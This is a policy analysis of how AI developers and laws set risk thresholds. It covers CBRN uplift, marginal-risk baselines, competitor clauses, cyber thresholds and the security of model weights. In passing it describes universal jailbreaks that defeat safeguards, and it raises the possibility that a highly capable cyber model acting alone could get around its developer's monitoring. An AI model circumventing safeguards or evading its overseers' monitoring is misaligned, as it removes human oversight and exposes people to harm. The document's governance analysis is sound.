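Developers reached that point in 2025. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in May, the company needed a stronger set of protections, called ASL-3, to release a model unless the model's abilities were sufficiently far from the thresholds. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month, it applied ASL-3 as a precaution. It had clearly ruled out that any earlier model had passed the novice threshold for CBRN weapons. It could no longer do so for Opus 4, though it had not established that the model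 had passed the threshold. Anthropic did not apply ASL-3 to Sonnet 4, which it released on the same day.

In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said he expected some successors of o3 to reach the High level (Fortune, 2025). He added that the world was not yet facing the creation of completely unknown biological threats. In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a system that could use a computer to carry out tasks, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, and it described the decision as precautionary.

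The laboratory trial was running that same summer. Its result is compatible with the companies' decisions, because they had decided only that the danger was too plausible to dismiss, and the interval includes a near doubling of successes. But the result does suggest that the "High" rating is easy to misread. Anyone who concludes from it that any graduate can now make a weapon with ChatGPT has gone well beyond the evidence.

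In May 2025 the novice threshold still separated Opus 4 from Sonnet 4, but it has since become much less informative. TokenFeed, a site that covers AI releases, reports that GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of OpenAI's fast "Instant" models to get a High rating in both biology and cybersecurity. By September 2026 Astra and the less capable Sol and Luna all had a High rating in biology and chemistry. Because models now nearly always meet the threshold, the important decisions are about how good the safeguards are and whether a model also helps experts.

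Judging safeguards again raises the question of whose abilities count. Anthropic's present policy commits it to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include automated filters on what users ask and what the model answers, and payments to outsiders who find ways around them. For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends that developers show their measures are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking" (tricking a model into giving answers it is supposed to refuse). How difficult that is depends on who is trying, so the test for safeguards, like the threshold for help, is relative to an actor's capabilities.

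The relevant actors in this later test include skilled people as well as novices. When Anthropic changed its policy in May 2025, it explained that the danger at the novice level comes from large numbers of people getting access to a model without its protections. It considered a universal jailbreak, which works on almost any request, a more likely cause than theft of the model. One skilled person could find such a jailbreak and publish it, and a novice could then use it without any skill. The novice would be like the business partner in the EDPB's example, whose means include the techniques of anyone it can hire, except that the novice might get the help for free.

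The expert thresholds are harder to test than the novice ones. Researchers can recruit 153 novices and give them harmless tasks, but they can't recruit a few hundred of the world's leading specialists, and nobody should run a trial in which a team develops a novel weapon. Developers have to rely on partial tasks and the opinions of the few experts there are. Anthropic has already had this difficulty with a different threshold, for models that could automate AI research. In February 2026 it said that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had reached that threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

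The two companies have also attached very different consequences to their expert thresholds. OpenAI's policy is to stop developing a model that reaches its Critical level in biology until suitable safeguards have been specified. At Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, the company plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise governments on detecting the most worrying threats. It recommends much stronger protections across the industry, so that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably or do catastrophic harm with a stolen one. But since February 2026 it has declined to promise to meet those recommendations alone, because a developer that stopped while others went ahead might leave the world less safe. GovAI's analysis concludes that, on balance, honesty about such limits is better than commitments a company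 won't follow in practice. That is a reasonable defence of the change, but under the new policy Anthropic would not have to hold a model back solely because it was proven able to replace a leading weapons specialist.

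## Choosing the baseline for added risk

Developers rarely try to estimate a model's absolute risk, meaning the total risk of disaster in a world that contains the model, because disasters on the scale their frameworks cover are too rare to provide a usable record. They more often estimate marginal risk, R₁ − R₀, where R₁ is the risk with the model and R₀ is the risk at the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes this as sensible in general, because a comparison can be informative even when the absolute probabilities are unknown. But the choice of baseline can determine whether a model passes.

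### Ten small increases

Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of completing a harmful task. Developers release ten models in turn, and each raises the attacker's chance by 10% over the previous model. One policy requires extra safeguards if a model raises the chance by more than 15% over its predecessor. Another requires them if the chance exceeds 1.5 times its starting value.

| Release | Attacker's chance | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the start |
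|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20% | 1.10 times | 1.10 times |
| 4 | 2.93% | 1.10 times | 1.46 times |
| 5 | 3.22% | 1.10 times | 1.61 times |
| 10 | 5.19% | 1.10 times | 2.59 times |

All ten models pass the first policy, although together they multiply the attacker's chance by 2.59 (1.1¹⁰). The second policy requires safeguards from the fifth release onwards.

A stricter limit on each release doesn't solve the problem. A 5% limit would catch all ten of these models, but twenty releases that each added 4.9% would pass it and together multiply the chance by 2.60, slightly more than the ten models would.

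The result of the first policy also depends on how often a developer releases models. If a company skipped every second release, each of its models would add 21% and fail the 15% limit. After five releases, the attacker would have the same 5.19% chance. A limit on each step therefore favours a company that divides its progress into small releases, even if it does so for ordinary commercial reasons. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could deploy better models more often than ever.

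### With AI and without it

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found that they did not consistently specify whether their baseline was pre-AI or post-AI. Because post-AI baselines can hide accumulating risk, the paper recommends that developers say which kind they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

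The last recommendation is the hardest to carry out, because a fixed baseline can show that the total is too high but not who should reduce it. If ten different companies had made the ten releases, the fifth would have to add safeguards for a rise that the first four had mostly caused, and it might reasonably object.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, draws a slightly different distinction in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It contrasts static historical standards, which a developer sets at one date and never adjusts, with marginal assessments, which compare a model with whatever is already possible. Historical standards are clear and consistent, but the Forum warns that they could "handicap development" if other companies proceed with weaker safeguards. Marginal assessments adapt to current conditions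 but allow "risk creep", the accumulation in the example above. The Forum leaves the choice open. A fixed standard would constrain its members, so they have an interest in warning against one, though the warning may still be correct.

A fixed baseline can include AI. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best models of 2023, when people already had GPT-4. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. For AI research, OpenAI uses 2024, when its researchers already had AI coding tools. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with the same researchers in 2024. One way to reach the Critical level is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for several months in a row. One practical advantage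 of this baseline is that the company can look up how long its own projects took.

Developers use these dates only to decide whether a model has a dangerous ability. They may then use a post-AI baseline to decide which safeguards are enough, even if their definition of danger uses a pre-AI one. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that Anthropic compared a model's abilities with a fixed 2023 baseline, but could reconsider the safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. OpenAI's framework combines the two baselines in the same way.

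### If a rival goes first

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, found that at least six of these frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors.

| Developer | How other companies' models counted in 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | It could lower its safeguards if a rival released a High or Critical model without comparable ones |
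| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | It could lower its security levels if public models with weaker security were about as capable |
| Meta | A model was Critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | The baseline included open-weight models that people could already get |
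| Amazon | The baseline included public research and existing tools, possibly other models |

OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done, then judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share evidence that they are. Anthropic's clause began in 2023 as an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened it to any rival that passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and said that if it used the clause, it would press the US government to regulate.

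Such clauses are unusual in other industries. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They found one partial parallel in virus research, where another laboratory may add little risk by working with a virus that several already have. But those laboratories work under strict government oversight.

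### What one decision changes

The argument for the clauses is that if an attacker can get the same help from a rival's model, refusing it inconveniences honest users and protects nobody. A company with limited money for safety should spend it where it makes a difference. Marginal assessment measures the effect of the company's own decision, which is all the company controls. Safeguards also take time and money, and Williams and colleagues suspect that companies worry about falling behind, although this reason appears in none of the frameworks.

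Every company can make this argument at once. Suppose five companies have equally capable models and all release them without safeguards. Each can truthfully say that attackers would have used the other four models if it had held back. Each company's marginal risk is then zero, yet together they have given attackers all of the models' capabilities. Read literally, Meta's wording has the same result. If two models can enable the same catastrophe, neither is Critical, because the catastrophe would occur without either one in particular. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

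Courts have met the same problem outside AI. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every operator liable for failing to protect its workers. It is uncertain whether a court would treat AI developers this way, but a company that recognised a danger, added safeguards and then removed them would find it hard to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

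A developer could answer that courts should decide blame, and that it only wants to know whether its safeguards still do any good. But it would still need evidence that it probably doesn't have. It would have to show that the rival's model is as capable as its own, and developers can struggle to assess even their own models. In May 2025, Anthropic could not tell whether its Claude Opus 4 had passed a capability threshold. The developer would also have to show that the rival's safeguards are weaker, but companies keep some safeguards secret and have no settled way to measure how well their own work. Competitive pressure would encourage it to overestimate the rival's capabilities and underestimate the rival's safeguards.

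The developer also has to know what attackers would do after its safeguards stop them. Suppose 100 people want help with the same harmful task and 60 of them try a well-known model, whose safeguards stop 54. If all 54 move to an unprotected rival and get the same help there, the safeguards achieve nothing. If only half move, removing the safeguards would help 27 people who would otherwise get no help. The clauses are safe only if nearly everyone moves. Williams and colleagues doubt that this will always happen, since attackers may not know which model is the most dangerous and may find an open-weight one hard to run. Attackers might also combine two unprotected models with different strengths and do more harm than they could with either alone.

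For some other harms, the argument fails completely. If a chatbot gives bad health advice, the harm grows with the number of people using it, whatever rival chatbots do. Williams and colleagues make the same point about models that might escape human control. If two companies each have a model with an independent 1% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%. The second company almost doubles the risk, and the first company's carelessness doesn't justify that.

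OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival prevents the worst kind of race, because two companies that both kept such a promise could not keep undercutting each other's safeguards. But the promise sets the minimum only just above the safeguards of the least careful company, which may have made no promises.

### Anthropic's third version

Anthropic dropped its old clause in February 2026 with version 3 of its policy, which separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In GovAI's analysis, this reversed the starting point for future safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong requirements and could weaken them if rivals did less. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It is keeping the safeguards it already has in place.

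Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) sets out the commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate the company's own AI research or dramatically speed it up:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
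- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and will delay until it can.

Under the remaining commitment, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match any competitor's clearly better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay to do so.

None of these commitments requires a delay in a close race where some competitors are careful and others aren't, which is probably the most likely situation. The change also matters when Anthropic is unsure what its competitors are doing, because the commitments to delay don't apply in that case. Under the old policy, such uncertainty was a reason to keep the safeguards strong, since the exception applied only when a rival had fallen short.

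The new policy is more open about marginal arguments, though. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution, it must publish its comparison with competitors and explain how this affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. When the marginal argument plays a major role, the risk report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, as well as from the chief executive.

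GovAI suggests preferring this to the old arrangement because a company that had promised to pause unless it could show that its marginal risk was small would be tempted to find it small. Under version 3, Anthropic can report a high risk without triggering a pause, so it has less reason to understate the risk, though the report may not lead to any change.

Anthropic can still do more than the policy requires, which seldom includes pausing a release. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

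### Two laws with opposite reference points

A developer's company policies can't exempt it from the law. OpenAI (2026) says some of its practices go beyond what the law requires. California and EU law treat existing AI in nearly opposite ways.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. It excludes the risk from information that the public can already get, in substantially similar form, from "a source other than a foundation model". (A foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data.) A developer can therefore exclude the risk from information that is also in a textbook or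 on a website, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot.

This baseline leaves out AI models but has no fixed date. The developer compares its model with the public sources available at the time, so a textbook published next year will count in later comparisons. Text written by a model may count too. If somebody posts a chatbot's answer on a forum, a developer could argue that the forum is a source other than a foundation model. If a court accepted this argument, the baseline would gradually come to include what AI models had added, as AI-written text spread across the web. To reject it, a court would have to expect developers to find out whether a person or a model wrote a web page.

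The exclusion is also limited to information, so it doesn't apply when a model carries out a cyberattack on its own, even if every step appears in a published manual. It may also not apply when a model combines scattered facts into a working plan, if no public source contains anything substantially similar.

The EU AI Act uses other AI models as its baseline. Under the Act, a general-purpose model presents systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties, if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, so the threshold rises as the leading models improve. Read literally, the definition could exclude a model by the end of 2026 that was among the best in 2025, even though it would help an attacker just as much as before.

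Tying the standard to the most capable current models has some advantages. If the EU had fixed it at the level of the best models of 2024, when it adopted the Act, the extra duties would by now cover many ordinary models, including those of small companies. Unfamiliar dangers also tend to appear first in the most capable models. But a standard based on how models compare with one another doesn't measure harm. An older open-weight model with no safeguards may be more useful to an attacker than a more capable model that refuses harmful requests. The Act's separate presumption based on training compute stays fixed unless the Commission changes it, so in practice it should keep some of these older models under the extra duties.

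The Act is also unclear on whether developers may rely on competitors' weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues read the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models as letting a company compare its model with open models when deciding how well to protect it against theft. This seems reasonable, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when anyone can download a comparable one. They find it less clear whether a company may make the same comparison when deciding what its model should refuse to do.

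### Finding people without AI

A pre-AI baseline is easy to write into a policy but increasingly hard to test, because an uplift trial needs a control group that uses only the baseline tools. In 2021 almost any group of volunteers would have qualified. Today, search engines put AI-written summaries above their results, and volunteers may have learned part of the subject from a chatbot before the trial began. Researchers can supervise a test that lasts an afternoon, but they can't easily monitor what people read at home during weeks of laboratory work.

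A contaminated control group makes the model look less dangerous. The trial imagined in the previous section had a true success rate of 30% with the model and 20% without it, so the uplift was 10 percentage points. If 40% of the control group secretly use AI that helps them just as much, the group's success rate rises to 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 30%, or 24%, and the measured uplift falls to 6 points. Detecting this smaller difference with the same reliability would take about 855 people in each group instead of 290.

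People who have grown used to working with AI could do worse without it than similar people did in 2021, which would exaggerate the uplift. Nobody can easily tell whether this error or the opposite one is larger.

A post-AI trial avoids these problems by giving one group the existing models and the other group the new one, but the difference in results is usually small. If a new model raises the success rate by a tenth, from 20% to 22%, researchers would need about 6,500 people in each group to detect the increase reliably. The largest laboratory trial described earlier had 153 people in total. A policy that requires safeguards only after a statistically significant increase over the previous model would therefore rarely require them, even if every model were more dangerous than the last.

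Researchers could reuse an old control group's results, but the tasks and participants would have to be comparable, and any error in the old figure would affect every later comparison. In the 2025 laboratory trial, for example, 5 of the 76 people who had only the internet finished the core tasks, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 3% to 14%.

A more promising method is to keep an old model and use it as the baseline for several years. If a developer tested every fifth release against the same archived model, it would need to detect a rise from 20% to about 32% in the example, which takes only about 205 people per group. Anthropic's reference to the best models of 2023 would allow this for harmless substitute tasks, at least with the models that are still available. The volunteers would still have to avoid newer models during the trial, but they wouldn't have to give up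 AI altogether, which would now feel unnatural to them.

Anthropic faced a similar problem in measuring its own research. One of its thresholds is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly results from automation. In April 2026 the company compared the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, which can only be estimated now that AI provides such help. By July the policy required progress to be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the best rate Anthropic had observed without such help, over at least three generations of models. The observed rate is better evidence, but requiring both comparisons makes the threshold harder to reach.

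### When the baseline is too old

Even with a perfect control group, using an old baseline can give the wrong estimate of the risk that releasing a model would add. If a company withholds a model in December 2026, attackers will still have the models that are already public, so an estimate based on 2021 would include risk that those models already pose. The Frontier Model Forum adds that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment has become cheaper since 2021, comparing people today with people then would overstate how much the model helped.

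The two baselines serve different decisions. By the eighth release in the example, the attacker's chance is 2.14 times its starting value but only 1.10 times its value after the seventh release. A government deciding whether to regulate needs the first number, while the company needs the second to judge what withholding the model would achieve. If the company publishes only the second, outsiders can't see how much the risk has grown since the start. Publishing both would follow the workshop paper's advice and make the marginal argument much less objectionable.

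Updating the baseline from time to time, as a compromise, can still hide the same growth, though more slowly. Suppose the policy with the 1.5 limit adopts a new baseline after the fifth release. The count starts again at 1, the next four models pass without new safeguards, and the limit next takes effect at the tenth release, when total risk has reached 2.59 times the original baseline. A developer that changes the baseline date should state how much the risk rose under the old baseline and count that rise towards the limit. OpenAI will soon have to consider this, because its 2021 baseline date is in the framework that, according to Axios, it began rewriting this summer.

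## Cyber thresholds and grades of attacker

A threshold for biological weapons can use a 2021 baseline with little adjustment for changes in the target, since a known virus is about as dangerous to people now as it was then. Computer networks change faster. Their owners install updates, replace old machines and hire security staff, so an attack that worked in 2021 may well fail today. Whether a model can break into a well-defended network therefore depends partly on what counts as well defended at the time.

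### How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that doesn't necessarily reflect METR's views, also has one.

| Threshold | What the model must do | Target | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for example by automating whole attacks | "Reasonably hardened" targets | "Existing" bottlenecks |
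| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws without human help, or carry out novel attacks given only a broad goal | Hardened targets, including many critical systems | None stated |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Not stated | A baseline without generative AI |
| METR's example | Succeed half the time at attack challenges, for no more than human experts would cost | Challenges that take a median expert eight hours | The cost of hiring experts |

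Several of OpenAI's terms change meaning over time. An attack strategy is novel only until somebody uses it, and a flaw is unknown only until somebody reports it. "Existing" bottlenecks could mean those of April 2025, when OpenAI published the definition, or those on the day of the test. Under the second reading, a new model that only matched its predecessor would remove no existing bottlenecks, because the predecessor would already have removed them.

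The High definition also doesn't specify the attacker. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the definition but adds that the model must give substantial help to "small organizations". This excludes help that only an intelligence agency could use. But an experienced ransomware gang and a dozen students are both small organisations, and a model could transform the students' abilities while adding little to the gang's. In its guidance, the Frontier Model Forum advises companies to be more detailed than this and write scenarios that specify the attacker and the stages at which AI would make a real difference.

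OpenAI counts itself among the possible targets, and it at least knows how well defended its own systems are. A model with High cyber ability that could also act alone for long periods might get around the company's monitoring, and OpenAI would then lose track of the model's other risks too. A High rating in cybersecurity therefore requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, while a High rating in biology does not.

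Google's baseline without generative AI avoids the problem of comparing each model with the last, but it is unclear whether defenders also lack AI in that baseline. If only attackers lack it, almost any capable model will add expected harm. If both sides lack it, a model that helped defenders as much as attackers might add none. The second comparison is closer to AI's real effect on the world but would be much harder to estimate.

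Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no cyber threshold, but the company addresses cyber offence in a separate framework that it published to comply with California's SB 53. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the company also lists the large-scale discovery of software flaws among four categories of catastrophic risk that it wants regulation to cover.

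### Defences change as well

Let m be the difficulty of the hardest attack a model can complete, measured in the hours a human expert would need for it. Let h(t) be the hours an expert would need to break into a reasonably hardened network in year t. The model crosses the threshold if m ≥ h(t).

Suppose m is 150 hours. If h(t) is 100 hours when the developer first tests the model, the model crosses the threshold. If companies then improve their defences so that h(t) is 200 hours two years later, the same model falls below the threshold, and a newer model that can complete attacks of 190 hours would also fall below it.

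This result can be reasonable, because a model that can't get into ordinary networks is less dangerous than one that can. But h(t) is a single number for networks that differ greatly. If one network in ten takes only 60 hours to break into, both models can do it, whatever their rating. Attackers can choose their targets, so the weakest networks may matter more than the typical one.

"Reasonably hardened" could also refer to what organisations do or to what they ought to do. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that in December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wanted IT teams to expose less to the internet and to install security updates within hours. If "reasonable" follows official advice, this immediately raised the bar for a High rating, although hardly any network had become safer. In practice, according to NCSC's *Cyber chief*, "tech on the cheap"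 leaves British organisations exposed to AI that can find their long-standing weaknesses. A threshold meant to limit harm should probably follow actual practice, because a model would be attacking networks as they are.

METR's eight-hour test avoids these problems by leaving out the defender. A developer can use the same challenges for years and get comparable scores. But the scores don't measure whether real networks have since become harder or easier to attack, and someone still has to judge how much the ability to solve an eight-hour challenge would help an attacker against those networks.

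### Scoring an attack

The Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems, includes a more explicit measure of an attacker, called "attack potential". An evaluator looks for ways to break the product and gives each one points for what the attacker would need, with more points for harder attacks.

The example below is invented, but its scores come from the standard's general table. It compares an expert who needs up to two months with a merely proficient attacker who needs up to two weeks with AI help.

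| Factor | Possible points | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 7 | 2 |
| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several kinds of expert) | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (known to very few people) | 3 | 3 |
| Opportunity | 0 (unlimited access) to 10 (difficult access) | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-made kinds) | 0 | 0 |
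| **Total** | | **20** | **12** |

An attack that scores 25 points or more requires attack potential beyond High. A score of 20 to 24 is High, 14 to 19 is Moderate, 10 to 13 is Enhanced-Basic, and anything lower is Basic. The attack in the example drops two grades, from High to Enhanced-Basic.

A product's resistance depends on the easiest attack that works against it. If this attack was the easiest, the product originally resisted attackers of Moderate potential, because the attack required more than they had. With AI available, it resists only those of Basic potential. The certificate is still an accurate record of what the evaluator found, but a buyer who relies on it for protection against Moderate attackers no longer has that protection.

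A large change in points can leave the grade the same, while a small one can lower it. A fall from 24 points to 20 does not affect the grade, but a fall from 20 to 19 lowers it. In the example, saving time alone would reduce the total to 15, and needing less expertise alone would reduce it to 17. Either change would lower the grade by one.

AI has less effect on the other factors. Suppose an attack needs sensitive design documents (7 points), access that is difficult to get (10) and specialised equipment (4). It scores 21 even if a layman could do it in an afternoon, so it stays High. Similarly, in re-identification, agents could replace a statistician's skill but couldn't open a private database. AI could still lower these scores somewhat, because a faster attack may also need less access to the product, and a model might work out some of what the maker keeps secret.

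The AI system could count as equipment. The standard gives 7 points for bespoke equipment, which includes tools with controlled distribution. An evaluator could reasonably put a restricted model in that category, which would bring the total in the example to 19, or Moderate. When the developer releases the model to everyone, it becomes standard equipment and the score falls back to 12. An AI company could therefore lower a firewall's real resistance by releasing a model, even if the company has never seen the firewall.

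### Security levels for model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's filters. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security against theft, each meant to stop most attacks by one class of attacker.

| Level | Class of attacker | Approximate resources for one operation |
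|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-level institutions, in standard operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions, in their top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

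METR's template requires SL3 before a company develops a model that meets its cyber threshold. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 across the industry for models that could replace a leading weapons specialist, but says the right level depends on who the strongest plausible attackers are. Google recommends what it calls level 2+ for both biology and cybersecurity, which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

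These classes combine skill with money, staff and infrastructure, but AI can give an attacker some of these without the others. Ten professionals working for three months would cost $300,000 at $10,000 a month each. If agents could do the same 30 person-months of work for $200 a person-month, it would cost $6,000. The lone opportunist in the SL2 row could afford that, and might need only a few weeks because many agents can work at once. The opportunist would then have the labour of a syndicate, but not its existing infrastructure or a contact inside the company. Agents also wouldn't provide a state's legal cover or its ability to intercept communications.

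A company at SL2 could respond to this by continuing to define the opportunist by resources, in which case SL2 now requires much better defences. Or it could define the class by the attacks its members can carry out. The defences for SL2 would then stay the same, but many more people could mount SL3 attacks, so the company should probably move up to SL3. Both definitions lead to stronger protection. It would be a mistake to keep the old defences while assuming that everyone with a small budget is still a weak attacker.

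Google risks making this mistake in its reasoning about biology. It accepts level 2+ partly because the groups that would gain most from help with weapons have low to medium resources, so they are unlikely to match an SL3 attacker's ability to steal weights. But OpenAI's recent models have High ratings in both biology and cybersecurity. A small group that got past a model's safeguards might get help with both the theft and the weapon. Google does at least tie its levels to the security goals in RAND's report rather than the specific measures, so it can change the measures without changing the level.

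Anthropic made a similar judgement about its own staff. In May 2025 it decided that its ASL-3 security didn't need to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Previously it had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders recruited by a state. One reason for the change was that relatively few employees might be able to steal a model. That number is likely to grow if employees with ordinary skills can ask an AI agent for help.

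### From High to Critical

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports results from a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the solver breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised for programming, scored 76% in November. OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level.

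OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced its first model with a High cyber rating on 5 February 2026, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative*. On the night of 6 August, after a few days of results, OpenAI decided that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra.

OpenAI's policy calls for a halt at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards. In August, however, OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new, stricter security requirements. This is consistent with the policy if the new requirements were the safeguards it refers to, and OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. Still, a reader of the policy might have expected a longer halt.

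The best outside evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's range "The Last Ones", which simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in.

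AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved this range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had rated High, never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours without human help, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

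This result supports OpenAI's line between High and Critical, at least for these models, since the range separated them completely. It also suggests that "reasonably hardened" is now too low a standard to be of much use in assessing the best models. But AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public can't get the same performance just by asking. Success on one simulated network also doesn't show how often the models would succeed against real ones, which vary far more and may have staff watching for intruders.

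Zero Energy's pass rate is now saturated for the best models, as were the tests OpenAI retired. Time and cost per success would still be informative for a while.

### What attackers were doing

Attackers outside the laboratory have been less inventive. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents. The attackers used software written for authorised security testing, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

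According to Martin, the NCSC stressed that the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, with tools that gave a typical attacker no new abilities. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) adds that the agency believed good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

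OpenAI's High level covers the risk that automation will multiply existing kinds of attack, not only the risk of new ones, so this doesn't necessarily mean the thresholds are too alarmist. The NCSC's account fits that description quite well, although the agency gave no figure for the rise and some of it could reflect better reporting. The attacks also show that a developer's safeguards can't stop an attacker who runs an open model, and may not stop one who buys access from a reseller.

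"Preventable" also needs some care, because if an attack costs almost nothing, attackers can try it on every organisation that has missed an update, including many that nobody would previously have bothered with. Cheap agents had the same effect on re-identification, where they mainly affected people who weren't worth an investigator's time. Good practice still works in these cases, but an organisation can't get away with neglecting it for as long. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts much the same pattern, with AI very likely to make attackers faster and more efficient but unlikely to change what they want.

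November's attacks and December's tests involved different kinds of attacker. The criminals used cheap tools on known weaknesses, while AISI used a leading model, with its safeguards off, on a network with no planted flaw. If open models reach Astra's level, the NCSC's reassurance that nothing is novel may no longer hold. The agency had already changed its tone a week later, when its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* warned that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

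### How much AI helps defenders

Finding a software flaw helps both people who want to fix it and people who want to exploit it. According to The Next Web, Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in software, including every major operating system and browser. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes this ability as a way to secure critical systems that also raises the stakes for hospitals and the power grid.

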